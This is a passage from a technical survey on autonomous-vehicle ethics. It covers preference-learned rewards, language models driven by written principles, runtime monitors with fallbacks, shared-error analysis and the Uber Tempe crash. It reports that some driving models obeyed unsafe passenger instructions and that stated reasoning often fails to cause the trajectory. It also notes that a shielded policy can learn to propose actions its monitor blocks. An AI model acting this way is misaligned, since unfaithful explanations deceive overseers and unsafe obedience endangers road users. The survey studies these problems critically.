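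Under strong changes, the policy without constraints averaged 165 violations per test. Fixed constraints reduced this to 4.76 and adaptive constraints to 1.55. The reward fell from 178 to 119 with fixed constraints and to 110 with adaptive ones, so most of the safety improvement and most of the lost performance came from having constraints at all. The software could read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, but a real car would have to infer them from its sensors.

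## Can a car learn ethics from human judgments or from a language model?

With constrained training, someone still has to write the formula for harm and set its limit. Two other methods try to avoid writing ethics as a formula. One fits a reward to the choices people make when they judge manoeuvres or drive. The other gives written principles to a language model, which then proposes or explains a manoeuvre.

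### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Most people would struggle to put a number on how bad a close pass is, but can easily say which of two passes is worse. A reward model is a neural network that learns from such comparisons. It gives each trajectory a score R, and the standard Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

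Suppose the model gives waiting behind a cyclist a score of 1.5 and squeezing past a score of 0.3. The formula then predicts that a person will prefer waiting 77% of the time. If a rater prefers squeezing past, training moves the two scores closer together. After many comparisons, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train a driving policy that earns high scores.

Only the difference between the scores matters. Someone who has to choose between passing a cyclist at 50 centimetres and at 70 will choose 70, although both are far too close. The fitted reward can therefore rank trajectories, but it doesn't set a minimum for an acceptable pass.

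### Two raters and 200 collisions

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to crashes that braking cannot prevent. It described each of 200 scenarios with 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each possible path. The policy could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two raters with no training in ethical theory compared pairs of trajectories and chose the more ethical one. The reward gave 70% of the weight to a model fitted to these choices and 30% to hand-written safety terms.

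A codebook defined the target for the "utilitarian" version as the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. The researchers trained the policy on 160 scenarios and kept 40 for testing.

| Method | Matches the codebook | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve left | 50% | All 200 scenarios |
| Always stay on course | 30% | All 200 scenarios |
| Trained with human feedback | 42.5% | 40 test scenarios |
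| Trained without human feedback | 90.3% | Best point during training |

The policy trained with human feedback was right in 17 of 40 tests, while always swerving left is right in half of the scenarios. With so few tests, the policy's true rate could be from about 27 to 58%, so it may be no worse than always swerving left, but nothing suggests that it is better.

Mbrice and colleagues attribute the low score to the raters, who they report preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to steering harm towards fewer people, and they say the policy learned this preference. But a dislike of intervening should discourage swerving in either direction, and in the 200 scenarios the policy did swerve right but never left. Sacrificing the car's occupants also need not conflict with the codebook, which counts only pedestrians.

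Another possible cause is overfitting, in which the reward model learned accidental patterns in a small set of choices. During training, the learned reward levelled off while performance against the codebook kept falling, which the researchers describe as overfitting. Testing the reward model on new choices by the same raters would help distinguish between the two explanations.

When the policy learned from a reward calculated directly from the scenarios instead of from human feedback, it reached 90.3%. The network can therefore learn to minimise casualties when the reward represents that aim, which suggests that the human-feedback part of the system caused the problem. The size of the improvement is uncertain because 90.3% is the best point on a training curve, while 42.5% is a test result.

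In the "Kantian" version, the correct answer was always to stay on course, so a program could be right every time while ignoring the scenario. The policy's success shows that the training software works, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge, but not whether a network can learn Kantian ethics.

The researchers nevertheless conclude in their abstract that a system trained on human feedback learns ethics "as humans live it". Data from two people in a college population cannot support a claim about humans in general, because one person's unusual views could account for half of the data. The researchers list this as a limitation.

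### Judging and copying ordinary driving

Larger sets of ratings cover situations that cars meet on the road. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 rare situations from Waymo's driving records, including encounters with cyclists. At chosen moments, experts scored three possible five-second trajectories from 0 to 10, and at least one of the three had to score above 6. These scores can show that a trajectory is bad in itself, which a choice between two trajectories cannot. But each score combines danger to the cyclist with comfort and progress, so a developer cannot tell how much risk the raters would accept to save time.

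Some preference data come partly from language models. The *DriveCritic* (2025) dataset pairs human drivers' trajectories with alternatives. According to *DriveJudge* (2026), GPT-4 labelled the preferences in this dataset and people then verified them. The human trajectory was preferred in 608 of the 663 pairs that involved a trade-off between lane keeping and progress, but in only 304 of the 503 pairs that differed only in progress. *VL-DPO* (2026) fine-tunes a driving model with guidance from a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, and then measures the result against the human ratings from Waymo. A car trained this way may learn preferences that come from a language model and that people have only checked.

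Developers can also learn from how people drive. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes methods that copy drivers' actions and others, called inverse reinforcement learning, that infer the reward behind those actions. *SocialTraj* (2025), for example, assumes that each driver trades off safety, efficiency and comfort according to hidden weights. The software looks for the weights that make the recorded trajectory most probable, assuming that trajectories with a higher total reward are more probable.

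Several rewards can explain the same behaviour, as *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. A driver who waits behind a cyclist may care about the cyclist or may only want to avoid scratching the car. Either motive would make the driver wait, so we can't tell from recordings of drivers waiting which one they had. A car that had learned only to avoid damage to itself would give a concrete post more room than a cyclist, because the post would damage it more.

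A car that copies human driving perfectly may still be unsafe around cyclists. In the 60 test trajectories in *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026), human drivers near cyclists were in unsafe states 39.0% of the time, although none of them hit anyone. The paper's method reduced this to 31.6%. These figures depend on the paper's mathematical definition of an unsafe state, but they show that human driving can concern a safety engineer even when no crash occurs.

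### Giving a language model written principles

Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system that looks up the relevant traffic law and passes it to a language model. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the model outputs a decision to stop and the reasoning behind it. Developers can use the same method with ethical principles.

*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, CPW-Drive, built from Confucian thought. A language model extracted keywords from 131 classical texts, and the researchers reduced the keywords to ten principles, including benevolence, propriety, moderation and empathy. For each of 135 simulated motorway scenes the researchers selected, a language model chose the relevant principles and wrote a line of reasoning and an action, which a researcher with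 a doctorate in Chinese philosophy reviewed and corrected.

While driving, CPW-Drive finds the three stored scenes most similar to the current one. The comparison gives 70% of the weight to where the surrounding vehicles are now and 30% to where they would be in one second at their current speeds. The language model receives a description of the current scene, the three cases and the available actions. It writes its reasoning and chooses to change lane to the left or right, accelerate, decelerate or continue as before.

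Bi and colleagues counted a run as successful if the car made 30 decisions without a collision. The table shows success rates for the full system and several variants over 200 runs in each of three traffic settings.

| Version | Four lanes, lightest traffic | Five lanes, medium traffic | Five lanes, densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian principles | 93% | 86% | 72% |
| Same scenes, no principles | 85.5% | 77% | 67% |
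| Same scenes, no principles, told to drive cautiously | 93% | 76% | 55% |
| General safety rules instead of principles | 88% | 72% | 44% |
| No stored cases | 84% | 70% | 57% |

The Confucian version did best overall, and it was much faster than the version told to drive cautiously. But in the densest traffic it beat the version without principles by only 5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Removing the principles also meant generating new reasoning and actions for the stored cases, so better example actions may explain part of the improvement. In the densest traffic, cases based on safety rules did worse than no cases. The wording and actions in the examples seem to matter a great deal, whatever values they represent.

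Avoiding collisions is also a poor test of ethics. For a more direct test, Bi and colleagues took one decision from each of 40 runs and used an existing automated evaluator to score how well it reflected Confucian values. The average score was 4.40 out of 5. The evaluator read the model's written reasoning, where the instructions required the model to use the principles, so the score partly measures Confucian vocabulary. The simulation contained only motorway vehicles, so it did not test how the car treats cyclists. Even with the principles, 28% of runs in the densest traffic ended in a collision.

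### Different wording, different answers

A car that relies on written principles should make the same decision when only the wording changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested whether language models do this, using everyday dilemmas that did not involve driving. Superficial changes reversed 7.5% of the models' verdicts, about as many as repeating the same question did. Telling the same story from another person's point of view reversed 24.3%. When the question format changed, the answers agreed only 67.6% of the time.

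In a car, software generates the description that the language model receives. "A cyclist is blocking your lane" and "you are coming up behind a cyclist" can describe the same scene, but they suggest different answers about who should give way. Naming an ethical theory in the instructions doesn't solve the problem. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports significant inconsistency across nearly identical scenarios even when the models had to follow one school of ethical thought.

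*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared how 75 versions of language models judged driving dilemmas with the average preferences of the Moral Machine's players. A model ten times larger was about 21% closer to the human average. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Takemoto treats closeness to the average as a sign of better moral judgment, but the players' preference for saving the young conflicts with German and EU rules, so a model could improve on this measure while moving further from the law.

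Questions about traffic law have clearer answers. In *DriveCombo* (2026), Ma, Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions about simulated scenes, using rules from five countries. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5 pro, answered 86.9% correctly when one rule applied but only 44.2% when one rule required an action and another forbade it. Guessing would give about 25%, and human drivers scored above 98%. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised the score on conflicts only to 47.4%, so poor vision was not the main problem. Further training brought a smaller model to 60.2%. The models date from 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

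Language models can be more useful for drafting rules than for applying them on the road. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that language models often missed applicable provisions of Chinese traffic law or retrieved irrelevant ones. Linking the law to structured descriptions of traffic scenes improved the accuracy of the resulting requirements by more than a third. The researchers built an in-car compliance monitor from these requirements. People can inspect drafted requirements before any car uses them, which they cannot do with decisions a model makes while driving.

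The instructions may also come from a passenger. *Language2Drive* (2026) includes six cases that ask a driving model for something unsafe or illegal, such as overtaking immediately or following less than a second behind another vehicle. None of the seven systems passed more than two of these cases under the strictest scoring. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 obeyed the instruction in two of the six cases when it should have refused. Six cases are too few to estimate how often models would obey such instructions, but they show that a model that follows instructions needs limits on which ones it follows.

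### Do the stated reasons cause the action?

Some driving models write a reason, such as "slow down for the cyclist", before they produce a trajectory. An investigator could use this reason to trace the car's decision only if the model based the trajectory on it, and the model may have used other information instead. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, calls this problem of faithfulness the field's central challenge.

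*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether written reasoning affects how a model drives by training models with different information removed. A model that wrote out its reasoning scored 92.38 in simulated driving, and one trained without reasoning scored 92.60. When the researchers replaced the first model's stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, it still scored 92.17. A model with neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.54. But removing the text about the car's speed, past movement and route reduced the score to 79.19. The models had mostly learned to continue the car's existing movement.

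In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on four existing models. They changed the meaning of the stated reason, kept the images the same, and measured how far the trajectory moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase to allow for the effect of wording alone. The effect was largest in Alpamayo 1.5, where rewriting the decision moved the trajectory an average of 64 centimetres. This is only 19.46% as far as blanking the cameras moved it, but it could matter beside a cyclist. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, generally reacted more to deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler than to changing its meaning.

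The researchers also checked whether the models' trajectories matched the directions they had stated. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset, and Alpamayo 1.5's did in only 71 of 155 scenes in another. Some of Alpamayo's mismatches may come from how direction was measured, because a car that moves slightly left can still end up to the right if the road bends right. AutoVLA's trajectory usually matched its description but depended little on the description's content, which shows that a stated reason can match an action without causing it.

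Some evidence suggests that the stated reasons are linked to the trajectory. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites an experiment in which Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor data of an earlier Alpamayo model. The trajectory changed 5.3 times as much when the stated reason also changed as when it stayed the same. This doesn't prove that the reason caused the change, because the disturbance could have affected both. But a sudden change in the reason may be a useful warning that the trajectory has changed too.

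Training can make the reasons more consistent. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to check whether a stated reason matches the scene, follows from one step to the next, and matches the trajectory. They then rewarded a driving model for passing these checks. Its faithfulness score was 4% higher than that of the best existing method, and it responded better to rare situations. They also proved that, if the checker were perfect, a model whose reasons determine its actions would pass every check, so failing one would prove that the reasons are not faithful. A model could still pass with unfaithful reasons if it wrote a consistent reason and calculated the trajectory some other way.

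When the car waits behind the cyclist, a log entry that reads "waiting to protect the cyclist" is therefore weaker evidence of its reason than the rejected trajectory in a log from Geisslinger's planner. Some developers also compress the reasoning into the network's internal numbers because writing sentences is too slow for driving, so an investigator has no written explanation to read.

### Preferences and what is right

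The best argument for learning ethics is that many ethical requirements are hard to define formally. Mbrice and colleagues point out that "minimise casualties" is easy to write but leaves out the context and duties that people consider. A fixed passing distance for cyclists has the same weakness.

People's preferences and driving habits do not determine what is right. Raters may share a prejudice, and drivers may routinely pass too closely. The people most at risk may also be a minority of the raters, so a reward fitted to everyone's choices can favour drivers over cyclists. The developer's theory could be wrong too. Mbrice and colleagues call their raters' departures from the codebook a bias, but this assumes that hitting the fewest pedestrians is always right, and the German ethics commission left that question open.

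Learning from human judgments is easier to defend when a fixed requirement protects people and the judgments only refine the car's behaviour within that limit. A developer could require at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist and use ratings from cyclists to learn when the car should leave more. If the learned part is wrong, the car may pass closer than it should, but it still has to keep the minimum distance.

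Neither method provides a formal guarantee of how the car will treat anyone. A reward model's accuracy on new choices is statistical evidence about similar choices by similar raters. It does not bound the policy's behaviour, because reinforcement learning optimises for high scores and may lead the policy to trajectories that the reward model wrongly rates highly. The principles in a language model's instructions are not hard constraints, and test results apply only to the model version, wording and traffic tested. Proving anything about the cyclist's safety would require a separate check of the proposed trajectory, whatever reason the model gave for it.

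## How do layered systems keep a learned driver within fixed limits?

One way to check a learned driver is to put simpler software around it. The learned driver proposes an action, and a runtime monitor compares it with fixed limits. If the action would break a limit, the car carries out a simple manoeuvre, called the fallback, instead. The developer then has to verify only the monitor and the fallback, not a network with millions of parameters.

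### Why the proposal does not matter

In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022), Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian proved that a design of this kind works for a car driving within one lane. A "nominal controller", which can be any algorithm, requests an acceleration. A small safety controller passes the request on or replaces it, so that the car never exceeds a given speed at or beyond a given point. For a stationary vehicle ahead, that speed is zero and the point is just behind the vehicle.

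Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the monitor checks it ten times a second. The learned driver can request an acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and the fallback brakes at 6 m/s². At full acceleration, the car would cover 1.5 metres before the next check and then need 19.3 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the request only if at least 20.8 metres are free. With 20 metres free, the monitor rejects the request and the fallback stops the car in 18.8 metres.

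Every check leaves a fallback available, as in the Munich method of online verification, so the car stays within the limit whatever the learned driver requests. The proof covers any request between the car's normal braking and acceleration limits, so it remains valid when the developer retrains the network.

The proof depends on the usual conditions, including that the car starts in a safe state and its brakes work as modelled. The monitor also has to run often enough. If it checked only once a second, it could allow the same request only with at least 40 metres available. The safety controller gets the stopping point from another module. If that module misses a cyclist, the theorem still holds for the stopping point it supplied, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will stop before reaching the cyclist.

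Small changes to the monitor's logic can also break the proof. Selvaraj and colleagues compared five versions of their design and used the proof tool to find dangerous edge cases caused by subtle differences between them.

The proof covers only manoeuvres that fit its assumptions about other road users. *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Li and Sifakis, 2020) gives a similar proof for obstacles that are stationary or moving in the same direction as the car. This covers following a cyclist but not overtaking one into oncoming traffic. A car that can stop in 18.8 metres passes the paper's test if it has 50 metres free. But stopping takes 2.5 seconds, and an oncoming car at 15 m/s covers 37.5 metres in that time, so the two would collide unless the other driver also braked.

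In simulation, a fallback can make a large difference even without a proof. *SafetyNet* (2021) added a rule-based fallback to a learned planner, which reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40% but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. The fallback most often took over because the learned trajectory left the drivable surface or touched another road user's predicted path.

### Blocking actions in training and on the road

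A developer can also run the monitor while the policy is still learning. Researchers call this kind of blocking "shielding." If the monitor blocks every dangerous pass, the policy can practise without hitting anyone, which matters most when it trains in a real car. But the policy then never receives the penalties that taught EthicAR to wait behind the cyclist. It may therefore keep proposing dangerous passes, and the car could make them if the developer removes the monitor before it goes on the road.

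If the monitor runs only on the road and not in training, the policy learns in a simulator where the car carries out every action it proposes. On the road, the fallback can then put the car in situations that were rare in training. For example, after the monitor blocks a pass, the policy might propose the same pass again, so the car repeatedly starts to pull out and then brakes.

Using the monitor in both phases reduces this mismatch, but the policy may learn to propose actions that the monitor blocks. Suppose the policy proposes squeezing past, the monitor makes the car wait, and waiting earns 8 points. If the training software credits those points to squeezing past, the policy will propose it more often. The developer can discourage this by penalizing each blocked proposal. A penalty of the wrong size makes the policy less useful, but the monitor still blocks the pass.

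### Choosing the level for a requirement

Selvaraj and colleagues divide driving into strategic decisions such as the route, tactical decisions over a few seconds, and operational decisions over milliseconds. The table splits the tactical level into manoeuvres and trajectories and gives an example requirement for each level.

| Level | What the software chooses | A requirement that fits |
|---|---|---|
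| Route | Which roads to take | Avoid the narrow road by the school when lessons end |
| Manoeuvre | Whether to follow or overtake | Do not cross a solid line to overtake |
| Trajectory | Path and speed for the next few seconds | Leave the cyclist at least 1.5 metres |
| Control | Steering and braking commands | Brake while the car can still stop before contact |

A requirement belongs at a level where the software has the information to check it and can still choose an action that meets it. A route planner can't predict where a cyclist will be in ten minutes. A control-level monitor can detect the cyclist's exact position, but if the car is already alongside with a truck coming the other way, it may have no way to restore a 1.5-metre gap. For the same reason, EthicAR's ethical limit applies at its decision level, before the controllers start to steer.

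Many requirements need checks at two levels. When a car is about to overtake a cyclist, for example, a manoeuvre-level check can establish that the car can pass with enough room. A trajectory-level check then has to confirm the distance throughout the pass, because the cyclist may move.

Mobileye is developing a layer that runs more slowly than the planner, interprets the scene and changes the planner's priorities. According to *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026), the layer can make the car avoid overtaking or yield more readily, while the planner continues to calculate trajectories in real time. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, said the layer is not safety-critical. A ban on overtaking that existed only in this layer would be only advisory, because the car could still overtake if the layer responded late or misread the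 scene.

### Ruling out whole policies

At the route level, a developer can calculate the effect of an ethical constraint before the trip. In the simulated city that Svegliato and colleagues used, each road has an 80% chance of light pedestrian traffic and a 20% chance of heavy traffic. The car can drive 10 mph below the speed limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it. A policy specifies the road and speed for every situation. A moral principle classifies each possible policy as moral or immoral, and the software finds the best moral policy.

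The software represents a policy by how often, on average, it takes each action in each situation. The reward, which depends on driving time, and the ethical requirements are both sums over these frequencies. To forbid speeding, the software gives every action that leads to speeding a frequency of zero. To allow some neglect of duties, it keeps the expected total penalty below a tolerance. Standard optimisation methods can then solve the whole problem at once.

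Svegliato and colleagues contrast evaluating a whole policy with using an "ethical governor", which checks each action only when the car is about to take it. A governor might let the car turn into a road because the turn itself is harmless, even if every way of continuing from there is forbidden. Evaluating the whole policy takes those later choices into account before the turn.

The table shows the loss in performance on three trips, compared with the best policy without ethical constraints.

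| Moral principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Also drive below the limit among many pedestrians | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Neglect duties up to a tolerance of 3 | 16% | 17% | 24% |
| Neglect duties up to a tolerance of 9 | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Do only what cautious drivers do | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Also avoid highways and crowded places | 41% | 94% | 30% |

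Two rows are identical, although Svegliato and colleagues derive one from divine command theory and the other from virtue ethics. The cautious drivers slow down in the same situations where the rules require it, so the two theories produce the same loss in performance. In this case, the content the developer writes into the principle affects the result more than the theory it comes from.

The penalty for avoiding highways and crowded places varies greatly by trip. On one trip it is 94%, which few passengers would accept. The principle also leaves out the risk to people who live along the detour.

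Forbidding a state guarantees that the car never enters it in the model, whereas a tolerance limits only the average penalty. With a tolerance of 9, the best policy has the car choose at random whether to speed on the first road, so a pedestrian's protection there depends partly on chance. If no policy satisfies the principle, the developer has to revise the model or the principle. Both guarantees depend on how well the model describes the city and on whether the car correctly recognises heavy pedestrian traffic.

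### Checking a language model's manoeuvres

SanDRA, by Lin and colleagues, works at the manoeuvre level. It gives a language model a written description of the scene, and the model returns three combinations of speed and lane choice, such as "decelerate and stay in lane", ranked best first. SanDRA translates each combination into temporal logic and adds formal rules on safe distance, abrupt braking and the speed limit. It then computes the reachable set for each combination in turn and uses the first combination that passes. If none passes, or the model responds too late, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

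In one test, the car was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". The language model, GPT-4o, ranked accelerating into the right lane first and moving right at the same speed second. Both would have led to a collision. It ranked slowing down in the same lane last. That option was safe but could not satisfy all the traffic rules, because the car was so close to the vehicle ahead that only abrupt braking could restore a safe distance, and another rule forbids abrupt braking without a reason. SanDRA switched to the fail-safe stop, which the formal rule counts as a valid reason for braking abruptly.

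Lin and colleagues then compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver, in three simulated motorway settings with 30 runs each. The ranges show the lowest and highest results across the settings. Distances include only runs without a collision.

| System | Runs without a collision | Average distance | Steps using the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | 95–117 m | – |
| SanDRA, likely movements, no traffic rules | 73–83% | 94–114 m | 7% |
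| SanDRA, likely movements, with traffic rules | 97–100% | 68–84 m | 25–26% |
| SanDRA, worst-case movements, no traffic rules | 100% | 86–114 m | 4–8% |
| SanDRA, worst-case movements, with traffic rules | 100% | 70–86 m | 26–27% |

The monitor prevented every collision only when it used worst-case predictions. When it used only the most likely movements of other vehicles, the car sometimes reached a position from which even the fallback could not avoid a crash. Ninety runs without a collision would on their own be consistent with a true collision rate of about 3%, so the proof is stronger evidence, though it assumes that other vehicles stay within the predicted sets.

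Adding the traffic rules made the car use the fallback in about a quarter of all steps and reduced the distance it traveled by up to 27%. Lin and colleagues explain that most simulations started with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it had to brake hard at the beginning. On average, even the versions with traffic rules both avoided collisions and obeyed all three rules in only about 20 of 30 steps.

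The check took an average of 0.033 seconds, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 77 metres. Checking all 12 combinations without a language model was also faster than waiting for GPT-4o's answer. The check therefore provides the safety, and the language model is useful for choosing among safe manoeuvres, for example to follow a passenger's wishes. The simulation contained no cyclists or pedestrians.

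### What companies say about their monitors

Waymo, Nvidia and Mobileye all describe layers around their learned drivers, but publish little about how well these layers work. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop", but also says the layer incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The proof by Selvaraj and colleagues requires a monitor that follows known rules, whereas a network's decisions have only statistical support.

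Waymo doesn't report how often the layer rejects a trajectory, how often it misses a dangerous one, or what the car does after a rejection. The company told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt also favour Waymo, because of its long head start.

In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, Nvidia runs an end-to-end network in parallel with a "classical safety stack". TechInformed reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said an evaluator switches to the simpler classical stack in situations it is "not very confident in". This is a driver-assistance system, so a person still has to supervise it.

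A switch based on confidence can fail when the network is confident and wrong. Checking the trajectory itself would cover some of these cases. Nvidia describes separate guardrails for its robotaxi platform, listing "deterministic, rule-based functions" such as automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning. These can help prevent a collision, but they may not trigger when a car passes 60 centimetres from a cyclist. The company gives no figures on how often the guardrails intervene or fail.

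Mobileye is the most specific about which rules its software does not learn. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, with RSS as fixed logic. The proofs about RSS therefore apply to this part of the design, under their usual assumptions. But the company doesn't publish the values it uses for response times and braking, which determine how much room the car leaves.

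In March 2026 the certification company TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for driverless cars, according to Mobileye (2026). Like the audits the UN rules require, the recommendation concerns the company's processes, not how its planner treats cyclists.

### Errors that the driver and the monitor share

Suppose the learned driver makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through once in 10 million hours. But if a tenth of the driver's errors come from faults in a perception system that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of those, a dangerous action gets through about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

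| Share of the driver's errors that the monitor shares | One dangerous action gets through every |
|---|---|
| None | 10 million hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 million hours |
| 1 in 100 | 910,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 hours |

Improving the monitor's own logic hardly helps once shared errors make up most of what it misses. In the last row, a monitor that missed only one in 10,000 of the other errors would increase the interval from 99,100 to 99,900 hours. Reducing the shared errors from a tenth of all errors to a hundredth would instead make the interval about nine times longer.

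Showing that the learned driver and the monitor share few errors takes a lot of driving. If a developer examined 300 of the driver's errors and found that the monitor shared none of them, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%. If the driver makes one error every 10,000 hours, collecting 300 errors takes 3 million hours. Simulation is faster but may leave out the unusual fog or reflection that causes both components to make an error.

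In companies' designs, a learned driver and the checks on it can share components. GM's *Compound AI* explains that the same perception outputs, such as maps and the tracks of other road users, can serve both the trajectory generator and the guardrails. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one foundation model predicts other people's behaviour, generates the car's trajectories and produces signals for validating them. Waymo doesn't say whether its validation layer also has its own perception. The simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates the car's driving are built on the same foundation model, so an error in it could also go undetected in testing.

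*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) analyses designs in which a reliable safety layer protects against failures of a particular learned function. It proves that the safety layer can use the outputs of other, independent learned functions without weakening this protection. For example, a layer that guards against missed obstacles could use the learned lane detector. But the guarantee does not cover lane detection errors, which could still make the car drift towards a cyclist.

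Mobileye tries to reduce shared errors by combining three systems. In its slides, a primary system predicts where the lane is, a guardian checks that prediction, and a fallback system makes its own prediction for use when the guardian rejects the first. A majority vote would not work, because three systems rarely predict exactly the same lane. The combination fails only if at least two systems fail. If each fails independently with a probability of one in 1,000, the combination fails at most about three times in a million.

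The independence assumption is crucial here too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence in their analysis of three sensing systems that vote. If each system fails with probability p, and any two fail together at most c times as often as independence predicts, the vote fails with probability at most 3cp². If p is one in 1,000 and c is 100, this bound is three in 10,000, which is still about a third of a single system's failure probability.

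Tests with deliberate faults show the same weakness. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several designs in simulation. In the two-channel designs, collisions increased when the same fault affected both channels. Adding a third channel let the car keep driving in more situations.

More separate channels also produce more false alarms if each can stop the car. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* notes that letting any one of three sensors trigger braking triples the probability of unnecessary braking. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), BMW's Personal Pilot L3 instead switches to a fallback trajectory when the car violates at least two safety constraints, each calculated from a different sensor channel. This avoids many false alarms, but the car may not react if only one channel detects the cyclist.

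### Why fair risk is harder to monitor than distance

A monitor can check a passing distance even when its measurements are imprecise. Suppose it measures 1.8 metres to a cyclist, with an error of at most 20 centimetres. The true distance is at least 1.6 metres, so the pass meets a 1.5-metre minimum.

Suppose the car is between a cyclist and a truck, and the monitor has to check that the planned trajectory divides risk fairly between the cyclist and the truck driver. The monitor estimates each person's risk at two in a million, but each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. The cyclist's true risk could then be anything from a ninth of the truck driver's to nine times as high, so the monitor can't determine whether the trajectory is fair.

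When a rule sets a safe distance, the developer can allow for uncertainty by requiring more room. A fairness rule has no similarly cautious option, because if the monitor uses a higher estimate of the risk to the cyclist, it moves the car towards the truck and may put too much risk on the driver. The monitor also has no standard manoeuvre to fall back on when risk is unfairly distributed, whereas braking usually restores a safe distance to whatever is ahead.

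A car could also pass every individual check while always moving ten centimetres towards cyclists to keep away from trucks. This pattern would appear only in records from many trips. A maximum acceptable risk, like the one in Geisslinger's planner, is easier to monitor because the developer can use a high estimate of each person's risk. But a car that stays below the maximum can still place most of the remaining risk on cyclists.

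### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is the most common fallback, but it can endanger people behind the car. Suppose another vehicle follows 15 metres behind, with both travelling at 15 m/s. The self-driving car brakes at 8 m/s², and the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². The vehicles collide at about 27 km/h. If the self-driving car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, they do not collide. If the following vehicle were a motorcycle, its rider would be in much more danger than the self-driving car's passenger.

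Monitors do cause braking this hard. In the tests in *The Safety Shell*, interventions based on RSS required braking at 8 m/s², while the three-channel design required this only in one type of test, at speeds above 10 m/s. When SanDRA used worst-case predictions without traffic rules, it obeyed the rule against abrupt braking in only 14 to 16 of 30 steps. Such braking transfers risk to the driver behind, sometimes because of a false alarm, even though that driver may be legally at fault for following too closely.

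Where the car stops also matters. If the monitor rejects the rest of a pass while the car is over the centre line, braking to a stop there would leave it facing oncoming traffic. Dropping back behind the cyclist or completing the pass may be safer. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives stopping on the shoulder as an example of a safe final state, but the car must also remain safe on the way there. Cyclists ride on the shoulder of many roads, so the car may have to cross their path to reach it. Pulling over can also be wrong after a crash, as it was in San Francisco in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it while pulling over.

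A developer can give the car several fallbacks and have the monitor choose the one that endangers others least. The software then has to predict what is happening behind and beside the car, and its choice of fallback can also be wrong. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* warns that the logic for switching between redundant systems adds failure modes, which research on safety algorithms tends to neglect.

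## What has driving on public roads shown about these constraints?

In the three best-documented failures of self-driving cars on public roads, the software had detected the person or the bus involved. Each car still did the wrong thing, largely because of how its designers wrote the rules for emergency braking, moving after a crash, or choosing between two duties.

### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software classified the woman in the last few seconds before the crash.

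| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
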